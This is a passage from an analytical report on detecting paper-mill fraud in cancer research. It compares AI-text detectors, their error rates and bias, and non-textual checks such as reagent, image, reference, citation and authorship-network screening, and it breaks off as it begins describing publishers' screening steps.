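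Retractions are also a biased sample. Journals will catch some AI-written papers because an author left in a chatbot's remark or an invented reference, and a classifier trained on those papers may learn to recognise careless users. One large batch of retractions can also skew the sample. *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* found that the most useful features were the number of references and general signs of writing quality, such as varied vocabulary. The preprint attributes this to Hindawi's mass retractions, which dominated its examples. Those features may be much less useful for finding papers from other mills.

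A team could avoid the wait by making its own examples. Whenever a new language model came out, the team could have it rewrite known mill papers, then train the classifier on the results. Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest that this could work, since a detector trained on a new version's rewrites usually caught nearly all of them. But the examples would help only if mills used similar models and prompts.

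The classifier would also have to keep recognising older styles, because the literature contains all of them. Detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts, but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. When the researchers instead ran 23 separate detectors and flagged an abstract if any of them flagged it, they caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts.

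A false-positive rate of 11.9% would be far too high for screening cancer research. The 2026 classifier wrongly flags between 1% and 4% of controls, and even that rate leaves doubt about many of its flags. When the researchers set a joint threshold for the 23 detectors, false positives fell to about the single detector's rate, but the system then missed one in six of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### A test that would settle the question

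The most direct test would use Nakajima and Mizuno's design. The team could take mill papers not used in training, such as the 3,094 in the external validation, and ask several current language models to reword their titles and abstracts. The classifier would then score both versions of each paper. Since the reported findings would stay the same, any change in the score would come from the wording.

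Mills may use AI in different ways, so the test should include light editing, complete rewriting and abstracts written only from a list of results. It should apply the same changes to genuine papers, to find out whether polished English changes the false-positive rate. The genuine papers should include ordinary studies from Chinese hospitals as well as papers from elite journals. About 400 mill papers for each type of AI use would be enough to estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points.

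If sensitivity stayed near 87%, rewording would do little to help mills avoid detection. The team would then need to score honest papers on the same microRNAs and cancers to check that the classifier was not simply flagging papers by subject. If sensitivity fell to 30%, the classifier would still be useful for studying older literature, but an editor could take little reassurance from a new manuscript not being flagged.

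Rewritten papers can only imitate what mills do, so a second test should use real mill papers from 2024 onwards. These would have to be identified by something other than their wording, such as repeated images, wrong reagents or an advertisement for authorship. Otherwise the sample would over-represent papers that had already been detected by their style.

The team could also retrain the classifier on papers published up to 2019 and test it on papers from each later year. A gradual fall in sensitivity would suggest ordinary ageing. If sensitivity fell sharply from 2023 or 2024, AI would be a more likely cause, especially if the classifier did no worse on papers from 2021 and 2022.

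Scancar and colleagues are best placed to run these tests because they have the model and the labelled papers. The model is private, but its training data came from public sources and the BMJ paper describes the method, so an outside group could train a similar classifier and test that.

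## Why spotting AI-written text does not spot fraud

If mills now write with language models, a journal could screen manuscripts for AI-written text, but this would not show whether anybody did the research, which is what fraud depends on. Commercial detectors only estimate whether a language model wrote the text, though the best of them rarely mistake human writing for AI writing.

| | Honest research | Paper-mill product |
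|---|---|---|
| No AI writing | A paper its authors wrote unaided | Most template papers from before 2023 |
| AI writing | A paper its authors translated or polished with a chatbot | A paper that a mill generated or reworded |

A perfect AI-text detector would show an editor whether a chatbot was used on a paper's text (the rows of this table), but not whether the paper is fraudulent (the columns). It would miss most of the 2,202 retracted papers used to build the 2026 classifier, because they were published before mills had ChatGPT. It would also flag every honest paper whose author used a chatbot to correct the English.

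### Three ways to look for AI writing

Trained classifiers work like the 2026 classifier, but their training examples are human-written and AI-written texts. One example is Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use.

A second group of methods measures how predictable the words are. A language model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a predictable text is more likely to come from one. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is lower for more predictable text:

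> perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If four successive words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, the perplexity is 2.2. If the words are less expected, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.04, the perplexity rises to 7.1. This approach is weak because people also write predictable sentences, especially in scientific abstracts.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022, before AI writing was common. Four simple word-probability measures flagged 99.8% to 100% of the manuscripts as AI-written. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two models, flagged almost none. The team used every detector as supplied, so the highest rates may partly reflect thresholds meant for other kinds of writing.

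A detector with a low false-positive rate can still miss too much AI-written text to be useful. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four public detectors, including Binoculars, on their rewritten *PNAS* abstracts. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, each detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version.

The third method counts words whose use jumped after ChatGPT's release. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) compared word use in 15.1 million PubMed abstracts with predictions from earlier trends. In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The method can estimate how common AI writing is across a large collection, but it can't identify which abstracts were written with AI, because some people use "delves" without it.

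### How accurate the newer detectors are

Recent commercial detectors rarely label human writing as AI-written. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 5,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it labelled only one as AI-written. A later version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of the 20,100 older web pages used as controls in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

These low rates apply to text that a detector labels as AI-written outright. Some detectors also label text "mixed" if it seems partly AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero, another commercial detector, on essays written before ChatGPT. Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use. GPTZero's rose only a little, but increased about tenfold when they also counted less confident labels.

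Pangram also misses much AI-written text. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer as fully human. Across all 23 model versions, it missed 45.2% of rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences. A "human" result is therefore weak evidence that a medical author did not use AI.

When a detector flags a text, the flag can't show how much of the work AI did. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015 in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract and, separately, write a new one from the full article.

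| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |

All three versions describe the same research by the same people, so the flags do not indicate whether the research was honest. The prompt was to improve the prose and make at least some changes, so the polishing went beyond correcting grammar. Many authors would ask a chatbot to do the same.

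Results are similar for medical writing. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to polish short research letters from a dermatology journal. According to a reply by Du and Koga (2025), *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, 97% to 100% of the original letters passed as human, but 75% to 85% of the polished versions did not.

The AI score also depends on which chatbot an author uses. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, GPTZero gave human-written abstracts an average AI score of 55.5% after Gemini had improved them and 19.8% after ChatGPT had.

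### How common AI writing is among ordinary authors

The best figures for cancer research come from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten of its journals from 2021 to 2024. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports that the detector found AI-generated text in 23% of the abstracts from 2024 (2,749 of 11,959) and 10% of the methods sections. It flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so very few of the 2024 flags are likely to be mistakes. The detector could not distinguish between text that AI had written, translated or edited.

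AACR requires authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did so, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Price (2025), *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, also found evidence that authors conceal or play down their use. Undisclosed AI use is far too common to identify the authors who invented their data, although it breaks AACR's rules and an editor might reasonably see it as a sign of dishonesty.

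Kobak and colleagues estimated from word counts that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts in medicine and biology were edited with AI. This is a minimum because many AI-edited abstracts contain none of the telltale words, and others contain words that their authors would have used anyway.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, improved the method. If a fraction q of abstracts contain a word, and earlier trends predict a fraction p, then the share that AI has altered is at least:

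> (q − p) / (1 − p)

For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, 17 percentage points more than the predicted 33%. AI could only have added the word to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17/67, or 25%, must have involved AI. The team then repeated the calculation with large sets of words. When a set is large enough that nearly every AI-edited text contains one of its words, this minimum is close to the true share.

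They applied this to 1.2 million open-access papers and estimated the share with signs of AI writing or editing:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The estimates depend on how people would have written without AI, which becomes harder to predict each year. Some researchers may have picked up words that chatbots often use, while others now avoid them. However, the results fit a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing. AACR's 23% for 2024 is also compatible with the 31% here, since detectors miss some AI-edited text.

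### What a flag says about fraud

Suppose a journal with a perfect AI-text detector receives 1,000 manuscripts. Mills wrote 100 of them, 90 with AI. The table shows how a flag becomes weaker evidence that a mill wrote a manuscript as more honest authors use AI. The second and third rows use the AACR figure for 2024 and Holzwarth and colleagues' figure for abstracts in December 2025.

| Honest authors who use AI | Mill papers flagged | Honest papers flagged | Share of flags that are mill papers |
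|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 23% | 90 | 207 | 30% |
| 68% | 90 | 612 | 13% |

When few honest authors used AI, a flag would have been good grounds for suspicion. In the last row, a flag raises the chance that a mill produced the manuscript from 10% to only 13%. Even if every mill used AI, that chance would rise to only 14%. If mills used AI less often than honest authors, a flagged manuscript would be less likely to come from a mill than an unflagged one.

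An unflagged manuscript in the last row has about a 3% chance of coming from a mill. That figure looks more useful, but it depends on the generous assumptions that nearly all mills use AI and that the detector never misses it.

Retractions also suggest that the link between AI-written text and fraud is weak. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2024 for 12 words that language models favour. At least one appeared in 15.8% of the retracted papers (262 of 1,657) and 8.1% of the others (245,741 of 3,035,375). Retracted papers were therefore about twice as likely to contain one of the words, but only about one in 940 papers that did had been retracted.

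Journals have yet to retract most of the bad papers from 2024, so the true proportion must be higher. The ratio of two is more informative. If it also held for mill papers, and mills wrote 10% of the literature, finding one of the words in a paper would raise the chance that a mill wrote it from 10% to about 18%. That is a small gain. Kousha and Thelwall also warn against treating even the difference they found as evidence that AI use causes retractions.

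AI-written text may be a better guide to a manuscript's quality than to fraud. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors rejected manuscripts before peer review substantially more often when they contained AI-generated text, wherever the authors worked. But editors also reject papers for being dull, unclear or unsuited to the journal, so these rejections are poor evidence of fraud.

AI-text detectors are better suited to enforcing rules about AI writing, which apply whether or not the underlying work is honest. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one of its tracks with the detector Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the track, without review.

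### A mathematical limit, and a reply

Better detectors would reduce the errors, but there is a limit to how good they can get. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that even the best possible detector satisfies:

> AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, called AUC in the previous section, is here the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

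TV, or *total variation distance*, measures how different machine-written text is from human-written text. For any collection of possible texts, such as all those that contain "delves", we can compare the probability that a machine-written text belongs to it with the probability that a human-written text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all collections. It is 0 if humans and machines are equally likely to write any given text, and 1 if they never write the same text.

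The bound follows from this definition because the texts a detector flags are themselves a collection. The share of machine texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. AUROC is the average share of machine texts caught across all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, so averaging this limit over those rates gives the formula.

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts could then catch at most 11% of machine texts.

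Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-written text may shrink as language models improve. It still seems to be large for some scientific abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors caught 99.9% of a familiar model's rewrites at a false-positive rate of about 1%, which requires a TV of at least about 0.99. The bound therefore doesn't explain why the detectors failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer. But these results come from a single journal and one fixed way of rewriting, and lightly edited text would be closer to human writing.

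Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reply that it applies to a single sample. With more samples from the same source, small differences add up, and the best possible AUROC approaches 1 as long as TV is above zero. The amount of text required grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving TV requires about four times as much text. In one of their experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two passages from the same source.

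Suppose that 55% of machine-written sentences and 45% of human-written ones have a certain feature, and that a detector counts the sentences in an abstract that have it.

| Text | Sentences | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 1 | 0.55 |
| Typical abstract | 10 | 0.67 |
| Typical full paper | 210 | 0.98 |

The detector would be nearly perfect on full papers and poor on abstracts. It would do worse on real texts, because the example treats sentences as independent. Sentences in one text share a subject and a style, so each adds less new information. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this dependence increases how much text the detector needs.

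Their main example is a social media account, where anyone can collect more posts. An abstract has a fixed length. An editor could check the full manuscript instead, but people and AI may each have written parts of it. In December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68% of abstract-length passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

The bound holds for any two kinds of text, including honest and fraudulent abstracts. Suppose a real laboratory and a mill each give the same chatbot a table of results about the same microRNA. The two abstracts could be almost identical in style and content, and then no detector could reliably identify which table was invented, however well it recognised AI writing. More text wouldn't help if the full manuscripts were just as similar. In practice, mills favour certain topics and claims, which leaves some difference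 for the 2026 classifier to detect.

Reese Richardson told Dominy that the race between AI writers and AI detectors is "an unwinnable game altogether". The mathematics doesn't support so strong a claim, since detectors can still do well with enough text and up-to-date examples. But even a reliable detector would do little to catch paper mills while so many honest authors use the same tools.

### Bias against non-native English writers

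Early detectors often flagged people's writing as AI-generated because its English was simple. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays for the TOEFL English test, taken from a Chinese educational forum. The detectors were nearly perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector (Liang, 2025, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*).

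The detectors probably flagged the TOEFL essays because their wording was predictable (low perplexity). The essays that all seven detectors flagged had more predictable wording than the rest. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the essays' vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though AI had now edited them.

Newer detectors do much better on these essays. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports that Pangram's detector flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, while an updated GPTZero flagged 7.7%. It also reports that Pangram's detector flagged 0.09% of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities. These are Pangram's own figures for its product and a competitor's, but AACR's data also show a low false-positive rate. AACR's detector, also made by Pangram, wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts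 from before ChatGPT. Even if non-native speakers had written all 40 of these and only a quarter of the manuscripts, their false-positive rate would be under 1%.

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection software, reported that its detector still flagged non-native writers significantly more often in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The median abstract in Holzwarth and colleagues' collection is shorter than that, at 248 words.

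The direction of the bias can also vary between languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech write less predictably than native speakers, the opposite of the result for English.

Park and colleagues ran the largest recent test on academic writing, comparing 135,389 manuscripts before and after professional editing. For manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing by a native speaker cut the false-positive rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised the rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Each manuscript had the same authors and research in both versions, so these detectors were responding to style. The study covered only free detectors, and its results may not apply to Pangram or GPTZero.

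Even a perfect detector would flag non-native English speakers more often, because they use AI more. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI use in 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries in 2025, compared with 72% of those from elsewhere. The figure was 82% for China, whose authors are already the focus of the dispute over bias in the 2026 classifier. If editors treated AI writing as a sign of fraud, they would suspect honest researchers outside the English-speaking world about twice as often as those within it, mostly for getting help with their English.

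## Checks that do not depend on wording

A chatbot can reword every sentence of a fake cancer paper and leave its DNA sequences, images, data, references and author list unchanged. Editors can check each of these against something outside the text, such as a gene database or an author's earlier work. Mills can learn to pass most of these checks, though some would be expensive to pass.

### Reagents and cell lines

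Byrne, Labbé and colleagues built a program called Seek & Blastn to find DNA and RNA sequences that do not match the gene a paper names. It extracts the sequences from a paper and compares them with known human genes.

In their 2022 study, Park, West, Byrne and colleagues used the program to screen more than 11,700 papers. They checked its results for over 3,400 of them by hand and confirmed wrong sequences in 712. Hand-checking takes the most work, because the program makes mistakes and someone who knows the techniques has to review each case.

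Cell lines are quicker to check, since public registers list misidentified ones. Many papers present BGC-823 as stomach cancer cells and BEL-7402 as liver cancer cells, but genetic tests have shown that both are HeLa cells, which came from a cervical tumour. In 2024 Byrne's group reported 235 papers that treated names such as "BGC-803" as separate cell lines, although the group could find no publication describing how these lines were established. The names look like misspellings of real lines, which an honest author could make, but it is harder to explain how anyone ran experiments on cells that may never have existed.

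A wrong reagent does not prove that a paper came from a mill, because honest laboratories also receive mislabelled cells and copy faulty sequences from earlier papers. A mill can avoid faulty sequences by copying correct ones from a genuine paper, and a language model with access to a gene database could check them. This would take little effort, so reagent checks will probably work better on older mill papers than on new ones.

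### Images

Software can find copied, flipped or partly reused images by comparing the images in a manuscript with one another and with those in published papers. According to *How to fight fake papers*, a review of research on the subject, Enrico Bucci scanned biomedical papers automatically in 2018 and found manipulated images in 6% of them. Among papers with images of gels, which separate DNA or proteins into bands, the share was 22%.

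Those shares probably include many papers by real researchers who altered an image to improve a result, so a manipulated image is better evidence of misconduct than of a mill. The same image in two papers with no authors in common is stronger evidence of a mill, because two unrelated laboratories would not produce identical photographs of cells.

A mill can get past this check by generating a new image. Editors can then ask for the original files, such as uncropped blots and the microscope's records. A mill would have to fake a consistent set of files for every figure. The request also takes up honest authors' time, and the journal needs somebody qualified to examine the files.

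### Where the data came from

A dataset's *provenance* is the record of who collected it, when, from whom and with what permission. Barnett's example of poor provenance is the three Kaggle datasets used in 135 published papers. QUT's *Study raises concerns about AI health-prediction models trained on unreliable datasets* probably describes the same research. According to its summary, some AI models for predicting stroke and diabetes risk may rely on datasets whose origins nobody can verify.

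An editor could ask which hospital recruited the patients, which ethics committee approved the work, and whether anyone there can confirm it. If nobody can answer, the data should not be used to support a medical prediction, however plausible the numbers look. Three datasets were used in 135 papers, an average of 45 each, so one enquiry could settle whether dozens of papers have a sound basis.

The Kaggle papers may not have come from mills. Their authors may have downloaded the data in good faith, and the person who uploaded a dataset may have invented it or failed to document it. A paper whose data have a sound provenance could still come from a mill, since mills can use real public data such as NHANES. A mill might claim that the data from a laboratory study are confidential, but some honest authors cannot legally share patient records, so a fair check would have to accept confirmation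 from the hospital.

### References that do not exist

Language models sometimes invent references with plausible titles, real researchers' names and correct formatting. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health and invented nearly 20% of their 176 references.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, searched for invented references in 2.5 million biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. Their system checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, comparing each title with the one PubMed lists under that number. A language model removed mismatches that were only formatting differences, and the system searched four databases for the remaining references. It counted a reference as invented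 only if none of the databases contained it. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The audit covered only the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers. Its figures are often quoted for PubMed as a whole, as in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

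Three reviewers checked 500 entries and found that the system was correct for 91% of the references it called invented, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be real. The team did not measure how many invented references the system missed. The number could be large, because the audit skipped every reference without a PubMed number, and an invented paper has no PubMed number of its own.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this gap by searching for the titles of 111 million references from four collections of papers. Some real references fail such a search because the source is obscure or software has garbled the title. The researchers therefore used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in their sample from PubMed Central.

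The *Lancet* audit's rate for late 2025 works out at about 0.013% of the references it checked, some 20 times lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate. Their estimate could be too high if something other than AI also made references harder to match after 2022. But both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024, so the rise is better established than the rate.

An automated check can also be badly wrong. In January 2026, an audit of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17% of their references could not be traced. İlter (2026) corrected that result in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. The first audit had read the references from PDF files, which garbled many of the identifiers. İlter used the papers' source files instead and found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented. None of the 939 references that the first audit had failed to trace was among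 them.

Most of the 13 entries mixed parts of real publications, and two carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted. Looking up the identifier would have wrongly confirmed those two as genuine. İlter found them by reading the entries.

### Why an invented reference may not mean a paper mill

An author who did all the research can still end up with an invented reference. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited a garbled version of a preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, who helped develop the search for tortured phrases. One of its authors said they had used ChatGPT to find relevant literature and added the reference by mistake. The journal corrected the paper. A chatbot can also change the titles in a reference list when an author asks it only to format the list, and the author may not notice.

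The distribution of invented references suggests that such carelessness is common. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) contained only one or two, according to CIDRAP. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in PubMed Central, where the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.018 points. If a few mills producing wholly invented reference lists were responsible, the second share should have risen more. In İlter's study, two papers contained 11 of the 13 invented references, but the sample was small, at 50 papers.

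Mills are probably responsible for some of the invented references. Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers from 2025 in one surgical journal with the same two core authors. Together they contained 15 invented references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and gut bacteria. Two people are unlikely to have such a wide range of expertise, so this cluster is much more suspicious than a single bad reference. A 2025 paper on urinary surgery in a cancer journal had 18 invented references among the 30 checked. That many would mislead readers whether or not a mill was involved.

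Zhao and colleagues also looked at who cites papers that do not exist. In PubMed Central, researchers listed last on papers with such citations had published 27% fewer earlier papers than those listed last on similar papers, but have since increased their output faster. This pattern would fit both inexperienced researchers who rely on chatbots and customers of a paper mill.

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, would treat an invented reference as possible misconduct when references serve as a study's data, as they can in a literature review. In the *Lancet* audit, reviews had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers. A reference check covers reviews, which the 2026 classifier did not screen.

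Checking references takes less work than checking reagents or images, but people still have to do some of it. The detection company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to an AI conference and sent 9,000 of them for human review, according to Naddaf and Quill. Mills have a commercial reason to avoid invented references, and they can run the same kind of check before submitting a manuscript because at least one tool is free. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

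### Citation patterns

If mills sell citations along with papers, the trade should show up in public citation records. Barnett and colleagues looked for it in molecular cancer research. They posted a preprint on 26 May 2026, according to Nature's *Fake cancer papers get more citations*. In October, QUT announced the journal version in *Suspicious citation numbers are a red flag for research paper mill slop*. The preprint and the journal version report the same study. 许's coverage of the preprint and Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026), on the version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, both describe an analysis of 33,159 papers and single out the same two journals.

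Of these papers, from 20 high-impact journals, the 2026 classifier flagged 4,085, or 12.3%. The team then compared the flagged papers with the rest:

- **Citations:** Flagged papers received 50% to 100% more citations within one to three years of publication. The gap narrowed as the papers aged.
- **Readership:** Flagged papers had fewer readers, and people opened them online less often.
- **Sources of citations:** Flagged papers mostly cited, and received citations from, other flagged papers. At *Molecular Cancer* and the *Journal of Experimental & Clinical Cancer Research*, 57% of citations came from flagged papers. The second is the journal whose two-year citation rate mills may have raised by 10% to 21% a year.

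The citation counts do not depend on wording, but the study uses the classifier's text flags to decide which papers are suspect, so it inherits the classifier's errors. It does not independently establish that any of the 4,085 papers came from a mill.

Random errors in flagging would make the citation gap look smaller than it is. Suppose mill papers received twice as many citations as genuine ones, and 30% of the flags were wrong. If the wrongly flagged papers were cited as often as other genuine papers, the flagged group would average 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 times as many citations as genuine papers.

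Errors related to subject matter could have the opposite effect, since honest papers on popular molecules also collect citations. Such errors are a weaker explanation for the low readership, because a popular subject should attract readers too. If authors cite papers as part of a sale, we would expect those papers to gain citations without gaining readers. The difference could also arise if readers of flagged papers use websites that the counts leave out. A stronger test would select suspect papers by their reagents or images, then compare their citations with those of other papers on the same molecule from the same journal and year.

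*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) describes an algorithm for finding groups of journals that exchange far more citations than a statistical model predicts. The model allows for the fact that journals in the same field tend to cite each other. A comparable baseline for individual papers would help to distinguish traded citations from those that reflect a shared subject.

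A mill could hide the pattern by citing its earlier papers less often or by spreading the citations across more manuscripts. The first option would give its customers fewer of the citations they pay for. The main drawback for editors is that a new manuscript has not been cited yet, so they can only examine the papers it cites. Citation patterns are therefore more useful for finding suspect papers already in the literature than for screening submissions.

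### Author networks and identity

When a mill sells places on a paper to separate customers, the co-authors may have nothing in common. Dominy reports that Leslie McIntosh of the research-technology company Digital Science compares this with art forgery, where copying a painting is much easier than faking its ownership record. Warning signs include co-authors from unrelated fields, affiliations that don't match an author's earlier papers, and hotels or private addresses listed in place of a university.

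Co-authorship networks can reveal the same thing on a larger scale. *Beyond genuine collaboration* notes that researchers associated with mill papers tend to have networks with a low *clustering coefficient*, the share of pairs among a person's co-authors who have also written a paper together.

Suppose an author appears on two papers with five co-authors each, and nobody else appears on both. The author's ten co-authors form 45 possible pairs, but only 20 of those pairs have shared a paper, which gives a clustering coefficient of 0.44. If the same five people had worked on both papers, the coefficient would be 1. Someone who buys places on many unrelated papers will have a low coefficient, but so will an honest statistician who advises many research groups.

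Exposing one network can identify many suspect papers at once. *Beyond Retractions* (2026) examined 120 publications from the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, a suspected authorship-for-sale operation. They included 117 articles in 56 journals, most of them established, from 12 publishers. Half of the publications had at least 41 citations, and only five had none. An editor at any one journal would have seen only a few of them, so the pattern was visible only across publishers.

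*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 publications connected to an authorship-for-sale network first identified in August 2022. Patents cited 480 of them, policy documents 57 and clinical guidelines 12. Of the 278 authors McIntosh traced, over 90% kept publishing after the network was exposed, and 23% were linked to a grant. Their later papers may be honest, but their connection to a known network gives editors and funders a reason to check those papers more closely.

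Advertisements are the most direct evidence of a sale. *How to fight fake papers* reports that 451 papers in Abalkina's published study may be connected to the Moscow company's offers. Checking papers against advertisements fails when a seller keeps the title secret until after publication.

Journals can also check their own records. The same review describes six papers in the *Journal of Community Psychology* whose reviewers always submitted their reports at the same time, which never happened with the journal's other papers. A shared submission time suggests that one person may have controlled several reviewer accounts.

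A mill can make its author lists more convincing by grouping customers from the same specialty or hospital, though it would have to wait for enough suitable buyers. It could also use stolen identities, which an identity check might catch. For editors, most of the work is assembling the records, since many researchers share a name and publishers don't routinely share information with each other.

### Combining the checks

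None of these signs should condemn a paper on its own, but several together can justify an investigation. In an invented example, a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, including 100 written by paper mills. One check flags 60% of the mill papers and 10% of the genuine ones, and another flags 50% and 10%. The table shows what happens when an editor investigates only the manuscripts that both checks flag.

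| Manuscripts flagged by | Mill papers | Genuine papers | Share from mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Second check alone | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Both, if independent | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| Both, if partly dependent | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| Both, if the second flags only papers that the first also flags | 50 | 90 | 36% |

The two checks are independent if a genuine paper that fails one is no more likely than any other genuine paper to fail the second, and the same is true among mill papers. In that case, only 10% of the 90 genuine papers that failed the first check, or nine papers, would also fail the second. But an editor who investigated only manuscripts that failed both checks would miss 70 of the 100 mill papers. Investigating any manuscript that failed either check would catch 80 of them, but the editor would also investigate 171 genuine papers.

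Combining two checks adds little when both respond to the same thing. An honest author who relies on a chatbot may fail both an AI-text detector and a search for invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with more signs of AI writing also had more untraceable references. A text flag and a suspicious citation pattern may both reflect a popular subject. The 2026 classifier flagged even 72% of the 873 papers with reagent problems, and nobody knows how much of that overlap comes from mills and how much from shared topics.

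Checks for wrong reagents and for authorship advertisements are a better pair, because a laboratory that mislabels its cells has no particular reason to appear in a seller's catalogue. Journals could test any pair by running both checks on the same well-verified genuine papers. With the rates in the table, about 1% of these papers should fail both checks if the checks are independent. If 5% failed both, as in the partly dependent row, slightly fewer than half of the manuscripts that failed both checks would come from mills.

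## How journals use the flags and whether detection can keep up

Journals can use software to check a cancer manuscript's wording, images and references almost at once. Kim Eggleton, head of peer review and research integrity at IOP Publishing, says shared tools now do "in moments" what used to take hours. Her comment appears on the website of STM, an international association of scientific publishers that runs many of these tools. People still have to establish whether a suspicious manuscript is fraudulent, which takes much longer.

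### From submission to decision

Suppose a hospital doctor submits a paper on a microRNA in gastric cancer to a large publisher. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations, describes four points at which publishers check such a manuscript:

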